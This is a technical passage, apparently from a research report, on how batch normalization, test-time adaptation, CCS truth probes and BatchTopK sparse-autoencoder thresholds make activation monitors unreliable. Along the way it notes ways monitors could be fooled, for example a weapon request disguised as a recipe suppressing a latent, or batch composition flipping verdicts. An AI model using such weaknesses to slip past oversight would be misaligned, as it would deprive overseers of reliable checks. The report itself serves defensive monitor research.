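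Even 32.0% is much worse than the 23.5% error of a network that normalized over 32 images in training. Better estimation cannot close this gap, since the estimates are already accurate. The network trained on pairs had learned from noisily normalized activations, which differ from activations normalized with accurate frozen statistics. Normalizing test images in random pairs reduced the error by about another 6.5 percentage points, but it makes the prediction for each image depend on its partner. Wu and Johnson avoided this dependence and got a similar improvement, to 25.2%, by freezing the statistics for the last 20 passes of training so that the network could adapt to them.

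An extreme case of the second kind of failure comes from RetinaNet, an object detector that applies the same classifying layers to five versions of a picture at different scales. Wu and Johnson trained it with one set of statistics for all five scales, and it scored 39.1. When they kept the trained network but froze a separate set of statistics for each scale, it scored 2.1. Each set was accurate for its own scale, but normalizing the scales separately removed differences between them that the later layers had been trained to use.

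Batches of similar inputs can have the same effect as tiny ones. In another of Rivoir and colleagues' tasks, a network had to recognize the phase of an operation from video, with 64 frames in every training batch. The network with batch normalization was right 89.6% of the time when each batch held four clips of 16 frames, but only 59.7% of the time when it held one clip of 64 frames, because neighbouring frames look so alike that their statistics are a poor estimate of those for surgery in general. The version with group normalization improved slightly with the longer clip, from 87.9% to 89.3%. Two newer variants of batch normalization, designed for video or for small batches, reached only 68.0% and 79.4% with the single clip.

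Statistics can also come from the wrong data. Wu and Johnson took a trained ResNet-50 and recomputed its statistics on 1,000 pictures with added noise. The error on other noisy pictures fell from 64.4% to 52.5%. Using statistics from low-contrast pictures, however, raised the error on clean pictures from 23.4% to 39.7%. An operator who re-estimates a monitor's statistics after traffic appears to change could likewise reduce or increase the monitor's error, and would need labelled examples to find out which.

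### Normalizing with the current batch

If training statistics fit badly after a shift, the simplest remedy is to normalize with the statistics of the current batch. Nado and colleagues argued for this method in 2020 and called it prediction-time batch normalization. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and on ad-click data. It improved accuracy and calibration on the corrupted images. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. Calibration can matter more than accuracy for a monitor, because the monitor compares the score itself with a threshold.

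Increasing the batch size beyond about 100 images added little. As described earlier, storing the statistics of one shifted batch of 500 images kept most of the benefit. Much of the improvement therefore came from using statistics that matched the shift, rather than those of the exact batch. Calibration was better than with training statistics even when a batch mixed many types of damage, a more favorable result than Schneider and colleagues got with mixed batches.

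The benefit is large under suitable conditions. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2023) later reported an error of 43.5% on CIFAR-10-C with frozen training statistics and 20.4% with statistics from test batches of 200 images.

Nado and colleagues also looked for conditions where the method fails. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected test set of natural photographs without artificial damage, batch statistics lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%, although they improved calibration. For a network also trained on 300 million other images, batch statistics did worse than frozen ones even on damaged images. Nado and colleagues suspect that such a large collection already contained similar damage, so the frozen statistics covered it. If so, batch statistics may help a monitor less when its training data were broad.

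### Updating the network during use

Test-time adaptation changes a deployed network during use, based only on the unlabelled inputs it receives. TENT, a method from 2021 that became a common baseline, normalizes with the statistics of the current batch and then adjusts the scale and shift of each normalization layer (the γ and β of the formula) to make the network's predictions more confident. This often helps because confident predictions tend to be more accurate, but a network can also become more confident by giving every image the same label.

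Su and colleagues tested how much these methods depend on batch size. Their network processed images with 15 types of severe damage, one type after another, with no signal when the type changed. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10-C, where random guessing gives 90%.

| Images per test batch | 200 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen training statistics | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
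| Batch statistics only | 20.4% | 20.8% | 23.1% | 31.6% | 38.6% | 89.8% |
| TENT | 19.6% | 26.3% | 74.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| Running average over test batches | 20.4% | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 21.6% | 25.0% |

The second row suggests that TENT's collapse comes mostly from its updates to the network, not from batch normalization. At 16 images per batch, using the batch statistics alone was less than three points worse than with batches of 200, while TENT was already far worse than no adaptation at all. TENT makes one update per batch, so smaller batches mean more updates over the same images, each based on less evidence, and a bad update affects every later batch.

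When a batch contains only one image, normalizing with that batch's statistics is enough by itself to ruin the classifier. The normalized values aren't all zero, unlike those for the single readings in the earlier example, because an image has many positions to average over. But subtracting each feature's average across the image removes that feature's overall strength, which probably carries much of the information about the image's class.

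The break-even point also depends on the task. With ten classes, batch statistics still beat frozen ones in batches of two. With the 100 classes of a similar collection, CIFAR-100-C, they won at 16 images and lost at four (52.7% error against 46.5%), and on ImageNet-C they also lost at four, though narrowly. Su and colleagues argue that small batches fail mainly because they contain too few classes, and only secondarily because they contain few images. With ten equally common classes, a batch of two contains 1.9 classes on average, whereas a batch of 200 almost certainly contains all ten. (Their own formula gives 1.82 and 9.57, because it treats every way of dividing the batch among the classes as equally likely. This doesn't affect the argument.)

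The remedy in the last row of the table, averaging the statistics over recent test batches, works well at every batch size. This doesn't show whether the number of images or the variety of classes matters more, because the average includes more of both. The remedy also makes an image's classification depend on the images that came before it, so re-testing the same image an hour later could give a different result, even if it is alone in its batch.

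### Streams of similar inputs

A 2022 experiment by Gong and colleagues separates the two explanations. They kept the batch size at 64 and changed only the order of the images in CIFAR-10-C. One stream was in random order, while in the other, images of the same class tended to arrive together.

With frozen statistics, the error was 42.3% whether images arrived in random order or grouped by similarity. With batch statistics, it was 21.6% in random order and 73.4% when grouped. With TENT, it was 18.8% and 76.4%. Batch size was the same in both orders, so the mix of classes must have caused the difference, as Su and colleagues later argued. This time, nearly all of the added error came from the batch statistics rather than from TENT's updates.

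The same happened on recordings whose order nobody had arranged. On video frames from a car, edited to look rainy, the error was 12.3% with frozen statistics and 35.4% with batch statistics. The losses were smaller, about six points, on two datasets of readings from wearable sensors and phones. Larger batches reduced the problem in the CIFAR-10-C streams because they spanned more classes, though a system that waits for a larger batch responds later.

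Gong and colleagues' own method, NOTE, had an error of 21.1% on the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream and 20.1% on the random one. It combines the per-input correction described earlier with a memory of 64 past images, roughly balanced across predicted classes, and updates the network from this memory rather than from the latest batch. The per-input correction alone reduced the error to 24.6% on both streams, so most of the benefit of adapting to damaged images did not require comparing one image with another.

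### Group and layer normalization

In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used TENT on three ImageNet classifiers to test whether networks that never compute batch statistics are safer. Two were versions of ResNet-50, one with batch normalization and one with group normalization, which divides the features of a single image into groups and normalizes each group. The third was a vision transformer, which is related to today's language models and uses layer normalization. The table gives accuracy averaged over 15 types of severe image damage.

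| Network | No adaptation | TENT, images sorted by class | TENT, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6% | 22.0% | 21.5% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalization | 29.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% |

TENT harmed the transformer in some cases, although its average accuracy doesn't show this. With the images sorted by class, TENT raised the transformer's accuracy on pictures with motion blur from 34.0% to 58.2%, but lowered it on pictures with frost from 26.3% to 12.0%. When all 15 types of damage were mixed, its accuracy fell from 29.9% to 16.5%. The transformer also differs from the other two networks in much more than its normalization, so the fairest comparison is between the two versions of ResNet-50. Group normalization prevented the near-total collapse in ResNet-50, but TENT still left the network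 less accurate than it was with no adaptation.

Niu and colleagues traced the remaining failures to a few images that produced very large updates to the network, after which it began to assign every image to one class. Their method, SAR, skips images on which the network is very uncertain, steers the updates towards parameter values where small changes do little harm, and resets the network if it seems to have collapsed. With images sorted by class, SAR raised average accuracy to 37.2% for the model with group normalization and 58.0% for the transformer.

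*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined the features inside networks as they collapsed. The features became strongly correlated, and the average feature increasingly pointed to a single class. Penalizing both effects raised accuracy by a further 21.9 points in one long test with group normalization and unbalanced classes. The paper still identifies batch normalization as a crucial obstacle to stable adaptation, but it also reports collapses in networks without it.

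Group and layer normalization therefore remove the part of the problem caused by shared statistics. Other inputs can still affect a network that keeps learning from its inputs, because its current state depends on all the inputs it has processed.

### From image classifiers to activation monitors

These failures cannot occur through a language model's own normalization layers if it uses RMSNorm. Before adaptation, the same was true of the transformer in Niu and colleagues' tests, which had an average accuracy of 29.9% on both class-sorted images and single images. The experiments in this section also do not measure how large the effects of rounding or competition for experts might be.

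These experiments are more informative about a monitor that has its own batch normalization layer. Most of the image networks had dozens of these layers, which leaves open whether one is enough to matter. Nado and colleagues tested this in two ways. Using batch statistics only in the last normalization layer of an existing network gave worse results on damaged images than using frozen statistics throughout. But when they trained a network with a single batch normalization layer, just before the final linear classifier, batch statistics in that layer gave most of the improvement in calibration. That arrangement closely resembles a linear probe that reads batch-normalized activations. One layer is therefore probably enough to cause some of the harm as well, though their tests assumed independent images and so don't measure it.

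The make-up of the validation batches could mislead the developers of such a monitor. Suppose they validate it on pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and normalize the scores within each pair. The higher score becomes 1 and the lower becomes −1, so with a threshold of 0 the monitor always flags exactly one of the two. It is right whenever the harmful request scores higher, and the probability of that is the AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.90 gives 90% accuracy. On single requests, with a fixed threshold and scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, the same probe could reach only about 82%. In deployment, most pairs would contain two harmless requests, and the monitor would still flag one of them, a false-positive rate of 50% on those pairs.

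The image experiments don't show how often a real monitor would make such errors. They measure error rates over classes that are usually equally common, whereas harmful requests are rare and an operator may allow false alarms on only 1% of harmless ones. A total error rate also hides changed verdicts, because it stays the same if regrouping the images corrects 50 mistakes and causes 50 new ones. In ordinary traffic, the mix of harmful and harmless requests may hardly vary from batch to batch, which would make batch statistics look steady until a burst of harmful requests arrived.

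The results on frozen statistics carry over with fewer assumptions, because many probes use such statistics too. RetinaNet's fall from 39.1 to 2.1 is a reason to check details that seem harmless, such as whether the means and standard deviations were computed over single tokens when the probe was trained on averages over whole prompts. Those values would be accurate for the tokens but wrong for the probe. Unlike a dependence on other inputs in the batch, this mistake affects every batch, so developers can find it by running a few hundred labelled examples through the finished monitor one at a time.

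## Experiments on detectors that score an input against a group

In the image experiments above, the batch influenced classifications as a side effect of how the networks normalized their activations. Some detectors use a group of inputs on purpose, either to judge whether an input is unusual or to subtract what the whole group shares.

### Anomaly detection with batch statistics

A generative model of images assigns a probability to every possible image, so a simple anomaly detector could flag improbable images. The usual measure is bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits per pixel value needed to encode the image with the model. A strange image should need more bits than a familiar one.

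Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, trained a generative model called RealNVP on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With frozen batch normalization statistics, the clothes took 2.92 bits to encode and the digits only 1.74. A detector that treats fewer bits as more normal would therefore have rated the digits as more normal than the clothes. With statistics computed from each test batch (training mode), the digits rose to 9.47 bits and the clothes hardly changed. The same happened with photographs. Each test batch held images from only one source.

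| Training images | Test images | Bits with frozen statistics | Bits with batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | MNIST (digits) | 1.74 | 9.47 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.44 | 11.10 |

Song and colleagues attribute the misleading scores to a model that is too simple for its data. If every training value is close to −1 or 1 but the model can only fit a single bell curve, the best fit is centred on 0. The model therefore assigns the highest probability to 0, although that value never occurs in the data, and foreign inputs that fall in the gap between −1 and 1 look very normal.

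The model computes a second coordinate by normalizing the first. The frozen statistics are a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the foreign inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, frozen statistics leave them near the centre of the curve. Their standard deviation is 0.29, so batch statistics stretch them outwards, where the model assigns them lower probability. Their average log-probability falls from −1.92 with frozen statistics to −2.38 with batch statistics. For the training data it is −2.84 in either mode, because a batch of training data has the same mean and standard deviation as the frozen statistics.

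In this small example, the foreign inputs look more normal than the training data even with batch statistics, but they can be distinguished because their score changes between the modes. The reversal in the real networks is much larger than the example predicts, perhaps because the distortion builds up over their many normalization layers. Song and colleagues also offer a more general interpretation, that a model trained with batch statistics learns how probable an image is given the other images in its batch, which in training were always clothes.

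Their detector uses the change between modes. To test an image, they put it in random batches of 64 that mix test and training images. Test images make up 10% of some batches and 90% of others. They average the image's score over each kind of batch, then rank the difference between the two averages against the same difference for training images. A familiar image should score about the same in both mixtures, whereas a foreign image's score should change as other foreign images replace the training images around it.

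With RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.07 using the plain probability, which means it nearly always ranked the two kinds of image the wrong way round. Using this test, the AUROC was 1.00. The improvement was also large where the plain probability was uninformative. For a model trained on clothes and detecting Japanese characters, AUROC rose from 0.47 to 1.00.

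However, the detector needs enough foreign images in the batch. Song and colleagues repeated the test by comparing frozen statistics with a single mixture, and varied the share of test images in it. The table gives the AUROC. PixelCNN++ is another generative model, and LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes.

| Model and training images | Foreign images | 15% of batch | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
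| RealNVP, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RealNVP, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the method reliably detects foreign images even when they are a small part of the test data. The table supports this only for the easier pairs. When 15% of the images were foreign, or about ten in a batch of 64, PixelCNN++ was not much better than chance at detecting ImageNet pictures. The experiment did not test batches with only one foreign image and 63 familiar ones, which would be closer to a monitor's usual input.

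Each test collection was also either entirely familiar or entirely foreign, so the experiments never scored a familiar image among foreign ones. The earlier example, with a frozen mean of 2 and a frozen standard deviation of 0.71, shows why this matters. Suppose the monitor now raises an alarm when a request's frozen score and batch score differ by more than 1.

- Four harmful requests that all read 5 have frozen scores of 4.24 and batch scores of 0. The monitor flags all four, although batch statistics alone missed them.
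- A harmful request that reads 3, batched with readings of 1, 2 and 2, scores 1.41 in both modes. The monitor misses it.
- A harmless request that reads 2, batched with three 5s, has a frozen score of 0 and a batch score of −1.73. The monitor flags it because of its neighbours.

Comparing the two modes therefore works well for detecting that a batch is unusual, but poorly for identifying which inputs in it are unusual. An operator could use the comparison to detect a sudden change in traffic, but it would be hard to justify refusing individual requests on this basis.

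### Capping abnormal activations

Frozen statistics can also make an ordinary classifier too confident about unfamiliar images. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on pictures of plants that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. In the last layer of activations before the output, the average activation was nearly the same for every unit on ImageNet pictures, but on the plants it varied widely between units and a few units were extremely active. The classifier adds up weighted activations to score each class, so a few extreme values can be enough for a confident answer.

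They suspected the batch normalization layers, which were applying means and variances from ImageNet to images with different ones. When they re-estimated the statistics on a batch of foreign images, the extreme activations disappeared, and average detection AUROC across four collections of foreign images rose from 0.86 to 0.97.

This is an experiment about causes, not a usable detector, because someone has to know which images are foreign to put them in their own batch. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound. It may even slightly overstate how well the method works, because the familiar and foreign images went through networks with different statistics, and that difference alone could produce some of the separation between their scores.

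Their much simpler practical remedy is to replace every activation above a fixed cap with the cap itself. They set the cap at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar images, which was 1.00 for this network. Suppose the confidence score is the sum of an image's activations, and a familiar image has activations of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 while a foreign one has 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. The foreign image then scores higher, 3.3 against 1.5. The cap lowers its score to 1.3 and leaves the familiar image's score unchanged.

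At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images as familiar, the detector also accepted 58.4% of foreign images. Capping reduced this to 31.4% and raised average AUROC to 0.93, about 60% of the way to the upper bound. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 75.1% to 73.8%. Because the cap is fixed, the method processes each image independently of any other input.

A frozen cap still has to be chosen well. With the cap at the 80th percentile, 41.5% of foreign images passed, but at the 65th, 74.6% did, which is more than with no cap. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise, so they didn't need examples of the foreign images they would later test.

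Mismatched batch normalization can't fully explain the extreme activations. Sun and colleagues found similar patterns in networks that don't use batch statistics, some with group normalization and others with weight normalization, which rescales a network's weights instead of its activations. Capping reduced the share of foreign images that passed from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalization and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalization. A network's weights are also fitted to familiar inputs, and they can produce odd activations on anything else.

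Language models with RMSNorm could therefore have the same problem, even though they have no frozen batch statistics. Capping might not help a probe on such a model, because many probes read a middle layer, and in the image network capping worked only in the last layer before the output. Capping any of the three earlier blocks of layers let through more foreign images than using no cap.

### Finding a truth direction from a set of statements

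A different kind of group normalization, unrelated to the layer of the same name, is common in research on whether language models represent truth internally. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe for truth without true/false labels, because people may not always be able to supply correct ones.

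The method starts from a set of yes–no questions. For each question, the researchers give the model two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and record the activations at the last token. The two texts in a pair differ in two ways. They end in different words, and one is true and the other false. The difference in wording is much more obvious in the activations, so Burns and colleagues remove it by subtracting a separate average for each answer:

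normalized "Yes" activation = "Yes" activation − mean of all "Yes" activations in the set

normalized "No" activation = "No" activation − mean of all "No" activations in the set

They also rescale the activations, but report that this matters less. A linear probe then turns the normalized activations of each pair into two probabilities of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

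(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + (min{p⁺, p⁻})²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when either probability is near 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

Suppose that, along one direction, the word "Yes" adds 10 to the activation, truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. If the right answer is yes, the "Yes" text has an activation of 11 and the "No" text has −1. If the right answer is no, the values are 9 and 1. In a set with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the "Yes" texts average 10 and the "No" texts average 0. Subtracting each group's mean from its texts leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one.

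Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The result for asking directly also depended on the group, because Burns and colleagues adjusted the threshold until half the answers were yes, which raised its accuracy by about four points.

### When the group has the wrong composition

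Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets. In the example, if the right answer is yes for 90% of the questions, the "Yes" mean rises to 10.8. The "Yes" text then scores only 0.2 when it is true, but −1.8 when it is false. The signs are still correct, but nine-tenths of the questions have a fifth of their former margin, so a little noise can flip them. If the answer is always yes, every text scores 0 because the normalization removes the effect of truth along with the effect of wording.

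This affects testing as well as training. When Burns and colleagues moved a probe from one dataset to another, they normalized each dataset separately. The probe often transferred well, but it used averages from a balanced sample of the new task. A monitor that receives questions one at a time has no such sample, so its developers would have to use old averages or wait for a group to accumulate.

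A second kind of imbalance causes errors even when the answers are evenly split. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested CCS on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy fell to chance, 50%. Two simpler methods that also use no labels mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. The result with CCS depended on the random starting point, and many of the probes identified the added word every time.

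They got a similar result with a more natural distraction, the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted what Alice thought of a review rather than the opinion expressed in the review.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the CCS objective doesn't distinguish truth from any other yes–no property of the questions, such as whether the prompt ends in "Banana". For any such property, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent, makes both terms of the objective zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe. Whether it does depends on which properties are most prominent in the activations, and therefore on what is in the set.

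Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that an added word can survive the normalization, even though it appears in both texts of a pair, because it can change the effect of the answer word. Suppose "Yes" adds 12 in prompts with "Banana" and 8 in prompts with "Shed". Subtracting the average of 10 leaves 2 or −2 from the added word, plus 1 or −1 from the truth. The "Yes" texts then have values of 3 or 1 with "Banana" and −1 or −3 with "Shed", so their sign depends only on the added word.

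They correct this by subtracting separate averages for the two kinds of prompt, 12 and 8 in this example, which leaves only the contribution of truth. The method finds the groups by clustering similar prompts. It clusters the average of the two texts in each pair, where the contributions of truth should cancel, so that the groups don't separate true from false.

On the language model Mistral-7B, the correction raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random added words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinion. A probe trained with labels reached 94% and 85%, respectively. The correction made no real difference when the wording of the whole prompt changed. With or without clustering, CCS scored about 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that described a careful professor. All the prompts in each set had the same wording, so there were no groups to separate.

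### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has made CCS easier to understand but not dependable. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained it from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets. It was always right on simple comparisons, but on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. They found that the second term of the objective pulls the probe towards the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not those directions relate to truth. Their replacement performs about as well as CCS and computes the direction with a formula, so it gives the same answer every time. It also indicates that CCS is unreliable on datasets whose pairs don't isolate a single property, a problem that a better algorithm can't fix.

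In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several alternatives under conditions closer to those a monitor would face. One task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Another used political statements, which most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. No method was reliable on the unbalanced sets or on sets where a distracting feature was more prominent than the intended one. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly.

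Canavan and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked the examples. AUROC shows whether an unbalanced group has caused training to find the wrong direction, but it does not detect a shift of every score relative to a fixed threshold, which the same imbalance can also cause.

Even a direction that is right at first may become wrong later in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS usually beat chance when there was no earlier conversation, but usually did worse than chance on questions relevant to a long one. Subtracting a better average can't fix this, because it shifts all the scores equally and so never reverses their order. The original evaluation could not have revealed the problem, because CCS doesn't determine which side of its threshold means "true". Burns and colleagues counted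 whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on each test set, so the reported accuracy could never be below 50%.

Group information can improve detection, but a good test result holds only for groups similar in composition to those tested. Developers who use CCS can avoid depending on live traffic by freezing the averages, as with any other probe. If they recompute the averages from live traffic, they would need to test the monitor on groups that are almost entirely harmless and on groups in which most requests come from one sender.

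## Sparse autoencoders trained with selection across a batch

In BatchTopK, a common design for sparse autoencoders, whether a latent counts as active during training depends on the other inputs in the batch. After training, developers replace this comparison with one fixed threshold, so a monitor that reads the latents gives an input the same score whatever other users send. The score still depends on the threshold, which is estimated from training text, much as a network with batch normalization depends on its frozen statistics.

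### Three ways to choose the active latents

For an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder computes the latents f(x) and the reconstruction x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b_enc and b_dec to bring x̂ as close as possible to x. The function σ sets most of the latents to zero, and the main designs differ in how it chooses the ones to keep:

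- TopK keeps the k largest values for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values in a batch of n inputs. One input can have more than k active latents and another fewer, as long as the average is k.
- JumpReLU keeps every value above a threshold, and training finds a separate threshold for each latent.

TopK gives every input the same number of active latents, even when the input contains little information. Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK to remove this restriction. With BatchTopK, some tokens had only one active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were beginning-of-text markers, which carry almost no information.

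For the same average number of active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, its reconstructions were closer to the originals than JumpReLU's, but they usually made the model's predictions worse than JumpReLU's did when researchers substituted them for the real activations. BatchTopK is also more convenient, because a developer sets the average number of active latents directly by choosing k. With JumpReLU, the developer has to train several autoencoders to find a setting that gives the desired number.

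### Replacing the batch with a threshold

Suppose k is 2 and each batch holds two inputs, A and B, so BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch. Input A has latent values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If B has 4, 2, 0.5 and 0, BatchTopK keeps 5 and 3 from A and 4 and 2 from B. If B has 9, 8, 7 and 6, those are the four largest values, and BatchTopK keeps none of A's.

To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest positive value that BatchTopK keeps in each of several batches. They average these values to get the threshold θ. At inference, the autoencoder sets every value below θ to zero. In the example, the smallest kept values are 2 and 6, so θ is 4.

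| Rule | A's active values beside 4, 2, 0.5, 0 | A's active values beside 9, 8, 7, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 |
| BatchTopK | 5 and 3 | none |
| Fixed threshold of 4 | 5 | 5 |

With the fixed threshold, A's 5 is active regardless of what else is in the batch. Its 3 is never active, although it was active in one of the two training batches. A latent that never exceeds 3 is therefore never active in use. JumpReLU could avoid this by learning a lower threshold for that latent alone.

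Real cutoffs vary over a much narrower range than 2 to 6. Bussmann and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096 tokens, so with k = 32 each batch kept about 131,000 values. With so many values, the smallest one kept, which is the cutoff, should be fairly stable between batches if the tokens come from many different texts.

The researchers chose not to select across the batch in use because they did not want a latent's activity to depend on what else was in the batch. They also pointed out that training batches mix tokens from many texts, whereas the tokens in a live batch may all come from one text and resemble each other. On GPT-2 Small, the fixed threshold gave slightly better reconstruction than batch selection. Their explanation was that each batch's cutoff is a noisy version of the same threshold.

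Later results in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) are consistent with this. The paper compared a constant threshold with TopK selection, both with an average of 64 active latents. The threshold raised explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, by 0.0013 for an autoencoder trained with BatchTopK, but lowered it from 0.8577 to 0.8511 for one trained with TopK.

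The fixed threshold is still normal practice. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses it for every autoencoder. Some developers calculate the threshold during training. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, it is a moving average, like the stored mean of a batch normalization layer, and each batch moves it 1% of the way toward that batch's value.

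Like frozen statistics, a fixed threshold can become outdated. Suppose unfamiliar text or a model update reduces A's values by a quarter. The 5 becomes 3.75, which is below the threshold of 4, so A has no active latents. TopK would still keep A's two largest values. BatchTopK would make the same choices as before if the other input's values also shrank by a quarter.

### What average reconstruction can miss

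Average explained variance can improve even if some latents no longer fire when they should. Suppose an autoencoder explains 86% of the variance, and one of its latents responds to requests for nerve agents, which make up one token in 100,000. If the new threshold stops this latent from firing and doubles the reconstruction error on those tokens, explained variance falls by 0.14/100,000, or 0.0000014. The gain of 0.0013 is about 900 times larger, so hundreds of such latents could stop firing and the average would still be higher than before.

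The threshold could just as easily help a rare latent. In the example, it restored A's value of 5, which batch selection had removed when the other input had higher values. Whether it helps depends on how far the latent's values exceed θ when its concept is present, and average reconstruction error contains almost no information about that.

Goodfire found a failure that barely showed in average benchmark scores. The company trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and, to save memory, stored some of the training procedure's running averages in 8 bits. This lowered AUROC on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks by only 0.0027, less than the difference between repeated runs. But on tokens at the start of a sequence, which Goodfire had left out of training and whose activations are about 14 times larger than usual, the reconstruction error was 23 times that of an autoencoder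 trained at full precision. These tokens make up a fraction of a percent of ordinary text, so they had little effect on the benchmark.

A different rounding method reduced the factor from 23 to about 2. But even at full precision, the error on these tokens rose from 2.8 times to 17 times the error on ordinary tokens when Goodfire increased the dictionary from 32,768 to 131,072 latents. These figures measure reconstruction error, and a latent might still fire correctly on a badly reconstructed token. They do show that a standard benchmark can miss a large failure on rare inputs.

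### When the number of active latents is wrong

Reconstruction error can also favour the wrong latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present at a time, and trained BatchTopK autoencoders on them with different values of k. With k = 11, the autoencoder recovered the features exactly. With k = 18, many latents were right but others mixed several features, and with k = 5, every latent was a mixture.

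The training objective caused the mixing. The trained autoencoder with k = 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built by hand with the correct features, limited to the same five active latents, had an error of 4.88. An autoencoder with too few active latents to represent every feature present can reduce its error by adding to each latent a little of the features that usually accompany it and subtracting a little of those that rarely do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when k is too low, training moves away from the correct solution even if it starts there.

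A mixed latent is a problem for a monitor because it responds to more than its own concept. They give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. If a latent for weapons contained a negative amount of cooking, disguising a request for a weapon as a recipe would lower the latent's value, perhaps below θ.

Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model, but k is probably often set too low. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, classifiers that used a few latents worked best when the autoencoder had about 200 latents active per token, while many published autoencoders have fewer than 100 active.

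Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared BatchTopK's single threshold with JumpReLU's separate ones. The two designs performed similarly when few latents were active, but classifiers that read JumpReLU latents did much better when many were. In a BatchTopK autoencoder with k = 750, some latents seemed to represent one feature more cleanly than at k = 200, while others had become more mixed. This is probably because the single threshold was too low for some latents and too high for others, and BatchTopK can't set a separate one for each. The latent with a value of 3 in the worked example is in the same situation.

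Separate thresholds can go wrong too. When Goodfire trained JumpReLU autoencoders with identical settings except for numerical precision, they averaged 17, 70 or 86 active latents, against a target of 100. The problem did not show up in the training loss.

### Strong latents crowding out weak ones

In the worked example, an input with high values took every place in the batch. Latents can also take places from each other. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "activation lottery", in which latents that activate rarely but very strongly take places from weaker ones that may be more informative. A fixed threshold stops this competition after training, but it can't restore a latent that training never developed properly. The smallest values kept in crowded batches also raise θ.

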